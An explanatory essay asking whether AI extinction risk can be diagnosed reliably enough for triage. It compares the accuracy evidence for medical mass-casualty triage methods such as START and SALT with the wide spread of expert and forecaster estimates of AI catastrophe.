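# Can AI extinction risk be diagnosed reliably enough for triage?

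## What does triage require, and what would it mean for AI risk?

Triage, from the French *trier* (to sort), means sorting casualties into priority classes when there is not enough care for all of them at once. Military surgeons developed the practice from the eighteenth century onwards, and emergency departments and ambulance services now routinely use versions of it.

People who ask which social problems deserve money and effort first have borrowed the word "triage". One such problem is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, for instance because people build powerful systems that they cannot control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing this risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it. Some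 of the volunteers who collected the signatures wrote in TIME that the most common worry they heard was that focusing on extinction risk would distract from the harms AI already causes. If money and attention are short, some of these problems will have to wait, and triage is one model for deciding which.

### Sorting casualties

Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, citing a surgical journal, defines a mass casualty incident as an event whose casualties vastly exceed what the local health system can handle in a short time. One of the most common triage methods for such events is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which takes about 30 to 60 seconds according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022). CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a reference page of the US health department, lists only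 five things to check: walking, breathing, breathing rate, circulation and the ability to obey commands. The responder uses the results to assign each person one of four coloured tags, without trying to find out what is wrong with them.

| Tag | Class | Signs that lead to it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Minor | Can walk | Unlikely to get worse over days |
| Red | Immediate | Breathes only after the responder opens the airway; or takes more than 30 breaths a minute; or has no pulse at the wrist; or cannot obey a simple command | Needs care within minutes, an hour at most, and can benefit from it |
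| Yellow | Delayed | Cannot walk but passes every other check | Serious injuries, but no significant decline likely for several hours |
| Black | Dead or expectant | Does not breathe even with the airway open | Dead, or unlikely to survive given the injuries, the care available or both; receives comfort and pain relief |

A responder may check circulation by pressing the patient's fingertip instead of feeling for a pulse. If the colour takes more than two seconds to return, the responder tags the patient red.

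The black class covers both the dead and people nobody present can save. SALT, a later method that a US working group derived from START, puts these groups in separate classes. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* requires the responder to judge whether the casualty is likely to survive "given current resources". This judgment is a forecast that depends on the supplies at the scene as well as on the wound.

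*Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) describes how surgeons have disagreed about whom to treat first. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard, treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed deferring slight wounds and those that would probably be fatal even with treatment, so that surgeons could focus on patients whom prompt care was likely to save. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, even an urgent, treatable case might have to wait if it would take up hours in which a dozen others could receive care. Larrey's rule requires judging how badly someone is hurt. Wilson's requires a prognosis with and without treatment, and the manual's also requires an estimate of how long treatment would take.

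Iserson and Moskop reserve the word "triage" for situations that meet three conditions. Care is at least modestly scarce, though not absent. A health worker assesses each patient, usually briefly. The worker then follows an established plan, usually an algorithm or a set of criteria. The requirement to assess each patient separates triage from what they call macroallocation, in which legislators or administrators divide funds among whole groups. They accept that people also use the word more loosely, for any decision about a scarce medical resource.

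### The argument carried over to AI

The looser use usually starts from scarcity. *On triage* (2012), from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, defends triage as the compassionate response to limited resources. Holly Elmore argued similarly in *We are in triage every second of every day* (2016) that anyone with money or time that could save lives is already choosing whom to save, and that refusing to think about the choice only makes it worse. She was writing about poverty and neglected diseases, but people in online debates about AI have since used her phrase to defend ranking extinction risk against present harms.

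Official guidance on AI also uses the word "triage". In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that unrealistic expectations about eliminating risk may lead organisations to use resources in ways that make "risk triage inefficient or impractical". This is weaker than the account in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, which reports that the framework tells organisations they must triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. The framework's advice concerns the AI systems that an organisation builds or uses, and it does not rank extinction risk against present harms.

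Written out in full, the triage argument for putting extinction first has four steps:

1. Money, skilled people, legislative time and public attention are too scarce to deal with every AI harm at once.
2. When help is scarce, it should go first where delay would be fatal.
3. Some possible AI harms would be fatal to everyone, and nobody could repair the loss afterwards.
4. Therefore the prevention of those harms comes first.

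The conclusion also requires that somebody can recognise the fatal cases in advance, a premise missing from the list. Step 3 describes what a fatal case would be like but does not establish that any particular system, research programme or chain of events is one. A surgeon who cannot tell a dying soldier from a frightened one cannot apply Larrey's rule. If Wilson was right, the surgeon must also know whether treatment would help, and a government or charity choosing between safety projects must likewise know whether a project would help.

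One reply is that the stakes make diagnosis unnecessary, because preventing extinction has lexical priority, meaning that it must be secured before any other goal counts at all. Whether or not this rule is sound, it departs from triage. START does not give a red tag to everyone who might conceivably be dying, because ambulance crews could then no longer use the tags to decide whom to take first.

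Scarcity alone does not favour extinction risk, and some critics who also start from scarcity rank other AI harms higher. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger. They would devote that limited capacity to surveillance, disinformation and other harms for which there is already evidence. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the 2023 statement, describes other AI risks as equally important and "much more urgent".

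But the critics need a diagnosis as well. Richards and colleagues argue that before AI could cause extinction, it would have to pass checkpoints, such as the full automation of the supply chains on which it depends, or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. These would be early warning signs that the risk had become pressing. Waiting is reasonable only if people can see the signs early enough to act. NIST makes the more general point that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

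The diagnosis also matters outside AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper about a leading argument for AI catastrophe, notes that doubts about how likely the catastrophe is may make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison.

### Risks, systems or money

Triage sorts people, but applied to AI risk it could sort at least three different things, and evidence that helps with one may be of little use for another.

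The most common choice is to triage kinds of risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 of them, ranging from false information to weapons and cyberattacks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) places risk situations on two scales, urgency and potential consequences, and assigns a response to each combination. Urgent but localised harms call for rapid containment, and widespread harms that build up slowly call for long-term monitoring. For harms that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, the priority is testing and safeguards before deployment. Everything else gets routine management. The scheme resembles triage's coloured tags, but it has no numerical thresholds like START's 30 breaths a minute, so two assessors could place the same risk differently without either making a mistake.

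The choice of scale matters as much as where a risk is placed on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) orders risks by severity, with irreversible ruin at the far end. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) orders them by evidence, with observable harms such as job losses and bias on the first level and speculative harms on the second. Extinction ranks at the top of one list and near the bottom of the other, which could happen even if both papers relied on the same facts.

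Individual AI systems are closer to patients because they can be examined. NIST advises organisations to prioritise systems by their assessed risk level and potential impact. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them, which amounts to a red tag. Unlike a casualty, though, an AI system is the possible source of danger rather than the one in danger, so assessing it is more like inspecting a ship for plague than giving first aid.

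Most of the public quarrel is about how to allocate money and attention. In Iserson and Moskop's terms this is macroallocation, and it can go ahead without any examination. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that if a field defines itself as the prevention of catastrophe, projects on present harms automatically lose priority, before anyone has compared how much harm each project would prevent. The triage analogy is also weaker for budgets because a grant, unlike a stretcher, can be split. Some research also addresses both present harms and catastrophe, and Richards and colleagues give the detection of manipulative behaviour in AI systems as an example.

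### Scoring a diagnosis

Medicine has standard terms for how well a sorting method works. A hypothetical disaster has 1,000 casualties, of whom 200 truly need immediate care.

| | Needs immediate care | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Other tag | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the method flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 720 of 800, also 90%. The 80 people given a needless red tag are overtriaged, meaning they get a higher priority than their condition warrants, and they take up care that others need. The 20 people the method missed are undertriaged, meaning they get too low a priority, and some of them may die as a result. Real methods rarely do this well. Bazyar and colleagues reviewed nine and credit only one with an overall accuracy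 above 90%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 180 of 260, or 69%. Unlike the other two shares, it depends on how common true cases are. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 needed immediate care and that the other two shares stayed the same. The method would flag 9 of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 others, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. The same problem arises in screening for any rare danger, even with a good test.

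Filling in such a table requires finding out afterwards who really needed care, which hospital records can show. For human extinction, the column of true cases is empty and would stay empty, because nobody would survive to record a case.

Reliability and validity matter even where no such table exists. Reliability is whether repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. Iserson and Moskop describe the reliability of emergency departments' five-level scales as good but not excellent, which means that two nurses sometimes put the same patient in different classes. Validity is whether a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Evidence of validity is also specific to a particular use, since a sign that predicts death from bleeding may not predict death from poisoning.

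The corresponding quality for probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

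### What counts as the fatal case

"Extinction", "existential catastrophe" and "global catastrophe" are different outcomes, and surveys ask about all three. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or permanent ruin, which in *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of people within five years, roughly 800 million at today's population. The word "catastrophic" alone can mean far less: Saeri and colleagues apply it to a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A respondent could consistently give a high probability to a catastrophe of that size and a tiny one to extinction.

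People blur the differences further when they talk informally about "P(doom)", their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, often with no fixed definition or date.

Getting from these definitions to a usable diagnosis is difficult for three reasons. First, estimates of the risk vary widely, even among people who have studied it closely and among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Second, experts dispute the threat models, or accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe, so it is hard to say which signs an assessor should look for. Third, researchers test AI systems for dangerous misalignment, meaning aims or dispositions that could lead a system to cause severe harm its developers did not intend, but NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The results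 of a misalignment test would have to hold in real use before assessors could use them like a triage tag on a casualty.

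## How accurate is mass-casualty triage in practice?

The hypothetical disaster with 1,000 casualties assumed that triage had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In *Does START triage work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) checked START's results after a real train crash against the same targets for each colour. None of the colours they tested met both targets. They chose 90% because they thought a more accurate method would be too complicated to use at a disaster.

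START dates from 1983, but Kahn and colleagues' much later study was, by their account, the first of any mass-casualty triage method to compare the tags with the outcomes of all the victims assessed after an actual disaster.

### A train crash in California

On 23 April 2002 a freight train and a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on in Placentia, California. A county-wide disaster drill was due to begin nearby an hour later, so the paramedics were ready and many ambulance staff had already gathered.

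Kahn and colleagues obtained hospital records for 148 of the people paramedics had tagged, and worked out which colour each should have received. Patients counted as red if they needed a life-saving measure, such as a blood transfusion or help with breathing, at the scene or within six hours of reaching hospital. Those who did not, but stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours, counted as yellow, and everyone else as green. The researchers left out the black class because only one person had a black tag.

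| Tag at the scene | Red by outcome | Yellow by outcome | Green by outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Paramedics tagged 66 people (45%) correctly, overtriaged 79 and undertriaged 3. They gave red tags to 22 people, including both of those who needed one, so the sensitivity for red was 100% and the positive predictive value was 9% (2 of 22). The sensitivity estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only two true cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%.

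The predictive value was low mostly because critical injuries were rare. If START had met its 90% specificity target, it would still have red-tagged about 15 of the 146 people who did not need red tags, and the predictive value would have been about 12%. The actual specificity was 86% across all patients. Kahn and colleagues report 77% because they left out everyone with a green tag.

Paramedics caused some of the errors by misapplying START. Hospital and ambulance records describe seven of the people tagged yellow or red as walking at the scene, so they should have been tagged green. Paramedics also seem to have treated anyone on a backboard as unable to walk, and to have given red tags to conscious patients who could not remember the crash. Kahn and colleagues could not determine how many of the remaining errors came from START itself and how many from the way paramedics applied it.

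The three undertriaged patients had a chipped vertebra, a spinal cord injury, and a concussion with a broken rib. None of them needed intensive treatment. Both patients who needed a red tag died, one on arrival at hospital and the other about six weeks later, so no patient in the crash was correctly tagged red and survived.

The tags were still informative. Half of the red-tagged patients reached hospital within 1.3 hours of the collision, compared with about 2.3 hours for the other two groups. When Kahn and colleagues compared pairs of patients with different outcomes, the one who was worse off had the more urgent tag 81% of the time. START ranked casualties fairly well even though it put most of them in the wrong class. A ranking is enough for an ambulance crew to decide whom to load first, but a hospital deciding how many operating theatres to clear needs to know the number of critical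 patients, and there were eleven times as many red tags as critical patients.

### Exercises and hospital records

Most of the other evidence comes from exercises, where accuracy is higher. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13 full-scale exercises in which actors wore realistic wounds and carried cards listing their vital signs. Responders correctly tagged 912 of 1,090 simulated casualties (83.6%), overtriaged 137 and undertriaged 41.

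A tag counted as correct if it was the one START prescribes for the signs on the card. The 83.6% measures how closely responders followed START, and it would be the same if START picked out the wrong patients. Even with the vital signs written down, responders mistagged about one casualty in six. They were more likely to overtriage casualties with a fast heart rate, although START does not use heart rate, so some were probably adding their own clinical judgment.

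Other exercises have produced similar scores. In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, police, fire and ambulance crews correctly sorted 208 of 259 simulated casualties using a new, faster method. In *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, Khorram-Manesh, Carlström and colleagues (2023) asked 163 participants in eight countries to triage five patient cards, with no time pressure. Those who normally used START separated red patients from the rest with 80% accuracy, compared with 83% for those who used Sieve, another common method.

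Franc, Kirkland and colleagues (2021), in *METASTART*, pooled 24 studies of START and found an average accuracy of 73%, with individual results ranging from 27% to 99%. Most of the studies used simulated patients, and most did not specify how they determined the correct tags. Those that did usually relied on expert opinion. Franc and colleagues point out that such studies mainly test reliability, meaning whether different people assign the same tag, and seldom test whether the tag predicts who needs treatment.

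Researchers can test triage predictions using the records of ordinary trauma patients, although these patients were not in a disaster. Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, applied START and SALT to the charts of 100 patients at a hospital in Akron, Ohio. A patient counted as truly red if they had surgery, a transfusion, a chest tube or a similar procedure within 12 hours. START classified 55 patients correctly, and SALT classified 65 correctly.

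In Akron, unlike in California, START undertriaged more patients (33) than it overtriaged (12). It identified as red only 4 of the 29 patients who truly were, and SALT identified 6. START's undertriage may be partly because it is based only on a patient's present condition, and someone whose breathing and pulse are normal on arrival can still need an operation that evening. The researchers also had to infer from written notes whether each patient could have walked.

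| Study | Patients | Standard for a correct tag | Correct | Overtriaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, START | Real disaster | Treatment and hospital stay | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Bhalla and colleagues, START | Ordinary trauma patients | Treatment and survival | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Bhalla and colleagues, SALT | Ordinary trauma patients | Treatment and survival | 65% | 5% | 30% |
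| Carenzo and colleagues, START | Actors | START's own rules | 84% | 13% | 4% |

START also misses many serious cases in larger collections of records. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents in trauma register* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies of trauma patients. In its pooled comparisons, START identified between 44% and 58% of the critically injured and correctly classified about 94% of the others as not critical. START was better at ranking patients by urgency. In studies of trauma victims listed in *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a review for a clinical guideline, it would rank a patient who died as more urgent than a survivor about 80% to 85% of the time, close to the figure from the train crash.

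There is little evidence from real disasters. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* applied START retrospectively to the records of 105 earthquake victims to test whether it would have predicted who could go home from the emergency department. START correctly classified 82% of those who went home but only 55% of those who did not.

Bazyar and colleagues judged the performance of the methods they reviewed "not desirable". But they overstated START's performance in one respect, by listing Kahn and colleagues' 90% target as if START had achieved it.

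### Does overtriage cost lives?

Thirteen hospitals shared the casualties of the California crash, so the needless red tags probably did little harm. Overtriage is more dangerous when it fills the only available beds. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, looked for this effect in ten bombings, or groups of bombings, between 1969 and 1995. For each, he calculated the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured and the share of critically injured survivors who later died.

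Overtriage here is a share of the patients given priority, not of all casualties. By this measure, it was 91% at the California crash.

Across the ten bombings, overtriage ranged from 8% to 80%, and the death rate among the critically injured ranged from zero to 37%. After the Guildford pub bombings of 1974, 2 of the 24 people sent for immediate care did not need it, and all 22 of the critically injured lived. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 77 of the 96 people sent for immediate care did not need it, and 7 of the 19 critically injured died. Frykberg calculated a correlation of 0.92 between the overtriage rate and the death rate, where 1 would put all ten bombings on a straight line. He concluded that overtriage can cause deaths that doctors might have prevented.

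The numbers in Frykberg's table do give a correlation of 0.92, but the result is fragile. Three of the ten entries have fewer than ten critically injured survivors, so a single death changes their death rates a lot. For the 1969 bombing of a US mess hall in Cu Chi, Vietnam, the table lists one death among three critically injured survivors, but elsewhere in the article Frykberg reports three deaths among the survivors. If all three were critically injured, the correlation falls to about 0.63.

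Something else may also have raised both figures. Beirut and Cu Chi were isolated, and Frykberg acknowledges that in such places everyone has to travel a long way for treatment, which both produces overtriage and delays care for the critically injured. Leaving out both bombings only lowers the correlation to about 0.90, so isolation cannot be the whole explanation. But the attacks also differed in explosive force and building collapse, and ten cases are too few to separate these influences.

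*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) challenged the finding with a computer simulation of a regional trauma system. More overtriage could accompany either more or fewer deaths, depending on its cause. It can rise because a disaster brings in more lightly injured people, who compete for beds, or because responders become more cautious and catch critical patients they would otherwise have missed. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected deaths more than overtriage did. Frykberg himself cites an earlier simulation in which cutting overtriage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

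Frykberg and three other surgeons replied to Hupert's team in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"* (Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, 2008). They objected that the team's model treated triage as a single decision and assumed an orderly queue of casualties, which real disasters almost never produce. They also added later attacks to Frykberg's graph, including the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. Both cities had coped better with overtriage than the earlier pattern would predict, and the surgeons could not identify why.

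The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that needless red tags do more harm once critical patients outnumber the teams able to treat them, but neither can say at what rate overtriage becomes deadly. That rate probably differs from one disaster to the next.

### When the criterion is doubtful

START's signs are obviously connected with dying soon. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several US states had plans to ration ventilators using a measure whose connection is less obvious, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. Intensive-care doctors devised it in the 1990s to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, and under the rationing plans a higher total generally meant lower priority.

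A score that describes how ill someone is may not predict whether a ventilator would save them. A COVID-19 patient whose lungs alone had failed could score at most 4 of the 24 points, and two such patients could have the same total but very different prospects. Long-standing kidney disease added points because the score depends partly on a blood test of kidney function. Two doctors could therefore give a patient the same score and both misjudge the patient's prospects.

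Rationing also makes some triage mistakes hard to detect. If a hospital withholds a ventilator because of a high score and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm the forecast, even if the ventilator would have saved them. Doctors can test the score properly only on patients who received treatment. Reassessing people after a few days does not help if the second assessment uses the same doubtful score. The black tag in disaster triage carries a similar risk, because a patient who receives only comfort care is unlikely to survive and show that the tag was wrong.

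### Why inaccurate triage is still defensible

Whether an inaccurate method is worth using depends partly on the alternative. Frykberg notes that the first people to reach hospital in large numbers after a bombing usually have minor injuries. Treating patients in order of arrival would therefore leave many of the critically injured waiting behind them. A method that ranks patients correctly four times out of five should do better. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker, however, and Franc and colleagues call for studies of whether START improves outcomes.

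Researchers can also measure how often triage goes wrong by comparing the colour of each casualty's tag with what happened to them. Within hours or weeks, most casualties have recovered, had surgery or died. Researchers may disagree about how to classify these outcomes, but hospitals have already recorded them. For example, Kahn and colleagues considered using a general score of injury severity to define a true red case, but rejected it in favour of the treatments patients had needed.

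Doctors who know the error rates can choose which mistakes to make more often. According to Frykberg, trauma centres in normal times accept overtriage of about 50% so that they miss almost nobody. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* cites the American College of Surgeons' 5% threshold for undertriage.

Khorram-Manesh and colleagues tested a tool that explicitly trades more unnecessary red tags for fewer missed red patients. It missed between 0% and 4.5% of the red patients, depending on which method the participants had used before, but between 34% and 49% of its red tags were unnecessary. On the same cards, START missed 8% of the red patients, and 31% of its red tags were unnecessary.

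START does not always err on the side of caution, though. It looked safely cautious in California, but in Akron it seemed to miss a dangerous number of seriously injured patients. Doctors who had seen only the California result might have assumed that START rarely misses anyone, and only outcome data from other patients showed otherwise.

Patients are also sorted more than once, which limits how long a mistake lasts. Armstrong and colleagues consider any single triage decision unreliable, even an experienced doctor's, and attribute the accuracy of the whole process to repeating it as the patient moves through the hospital. A computer model in *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* gives this view some support. On its main measure of how trauma teams cope with a heavy load, repeated triage with 80% accuracy did about as well as a single round with no errors, although teams using repeated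 triage spent less of their time on urgent casualties.

Gains in exercises have been smaller. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports 75.4% accuracy for its two-stage exercise and cites earlier figures of 63.3% for one round of hospital triage and 70.0% for two. A second look may help more if it uses new information. In *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Sono-Triage*, Sinha, Bhoi and colleagues (2026) studied nurses in India who examined yellow-tagged patients with ultrasound during four real incidents. Ultrasound can reveal internal bleeding, which START's checks may miss in the early stages of the bleed.

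Triage can therefore work without high accuracy, provided that someone can find out how often and in which direction the sorting goes wrong, and staff can change a wrong tag while the change can still help. START came close to this standard in California with 45% of its tags correct, because hospitals re-examined the patients and kept records that revealed the mistakes. A method reported to be 95% accurate would not meet the standard if nobody could check the figure. Estimates of AI risk should face the same test. Unlike a demand for 90% accuracy, it allows frequent errors but requires that people can discover them in time to correct them.

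## How far apart are estimates of AI extinction risk?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or do something comparably bad, range from less than one in a million to 99.99%. Some of this gap arises because people have different disasters, deadlines and assumptions in mind, and some because researchers ask different groups of people. But even people with similar expertise who answer the same question at the same time can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

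### Recent estimates

The newest large survey is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

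In the ninth wave of its panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that kills over 10% of people. Panellists answered under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

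Combining these into one overall figure requires a probability for each scenario. An expert who accepted both medians for 2100 would arrive at 4% if they gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the remaining 75%, or 8% if they reversed those probabilities. An earlier wave of LEAP included a question about the scenarios, but panellists had to predict how the panel itself would later classify AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and readers of its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting the error.

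People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, attendees of a summit on existential security estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

Some researchers at AI companies have published estimates for extinction alone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems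 despite safety risk*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected other public estimates of P(doom). The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk gave about 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gave no number but called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, gave 10% to 20% but said that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

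Other evidence of concern does not include probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could hold that view while putting the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50%.

### Older surveys

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Everyone also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example. The median answer was 10% for one of these four questions and 5% for the other three, according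 to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The most detailed evidence is older still, and comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 59 questions about threats to humanity. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and could then revise their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

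The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives participants a reason to learn what others think, but they could also score well by predicting a shared mistake.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

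The table also includes Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Metaculus users' mean estimate of the risk of human extinction, or near-extinction, from any cause.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Horizon and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100, slow AI progress | Median 2% |
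| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100, rapid AI progress | Median 10% |
| March 2026 | Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction, any cause | 2100 | Mean 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 100 years, or no limit | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
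| June–October 2022 | 88 XPT superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | 29 XPT AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| June–October 2022 | 88 XPT superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| June–October 2022 | 30 XPT AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 12% |

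### Different questions

In XPT, the same people estimated the risk of both a global catastrophe and extinction, which gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. The median estimate for catastrophe was four times the median for extinction among experts, and between five and six times among superforecasters. Comparing one group's catastrophe figure with another's extinction figure could therefore suggest a large disagreement where none exists.

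Including disempowerment probably makes an even bigger difference for some people. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and thought such a future might not be bad. Another would not have counted a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The summit question did not mention AI, and one attendee was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

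News reports can mix up these outcomes further. Scribner's article about how AI could kill everyone includes a chart that puts the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The figure comes from Saeri and colleagues' expert survey, which counts harms far less severe than extinction as "catastrophic".

Deadlines are just as easy to confuse. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade correctly, then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long. His estimate is also hard to compare with estimates for 2100. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but the total could stay close to 10% if nearly all the danger lies in the next ten years.

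In XPT, how far apart the two groups appear depends on the deadline. The experts' median for extinction was about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030. But the absolute gap for 2030 was tiny, because the experts' median was only 0.02%.

Estimates also depend on what people assume about AI progress. The LEAP experts' median for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. When the XPT superforecasters were asked to assume that AI as capable as humans, or able to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. Some of their optimism in 2022 therefore came from doubt that such AI would exist soon. Their forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT was released, so the XPT median of 0.38% may be a poor guide to what superforecasters would answer now.

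Other people attach conditions to their warnings without giving a number. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, describes what he expects if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". An overall probability would also depend on how likely he thinks people are to build it that way.

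### Different people

The summit attendees were leaders in a field that exists to prevent catastrophe. People who consider the danger negligible rarely enter that field, so its members' median estimate is likely to be higher than that of AI experts in general. The organisers acknowledge this, and also that publishing only the answers of attendees who agreed to it may have biased the results further. Some readers also thought the guest list favoured one circle of organisations over others that worry about AI.

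Lists of public P(doom) figures probably have a similar bias. People who find AI extinction far-fetched have little reason to estimate its probability, and LeCun's comparison with nuclear war cannot be averaged with numerical estimates.

The 2023 survey reached a broader group, but 85% of the people invited did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in connection with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. If researchers who shared that concern were more likely to respond, the survey's risk estimates would be too high.

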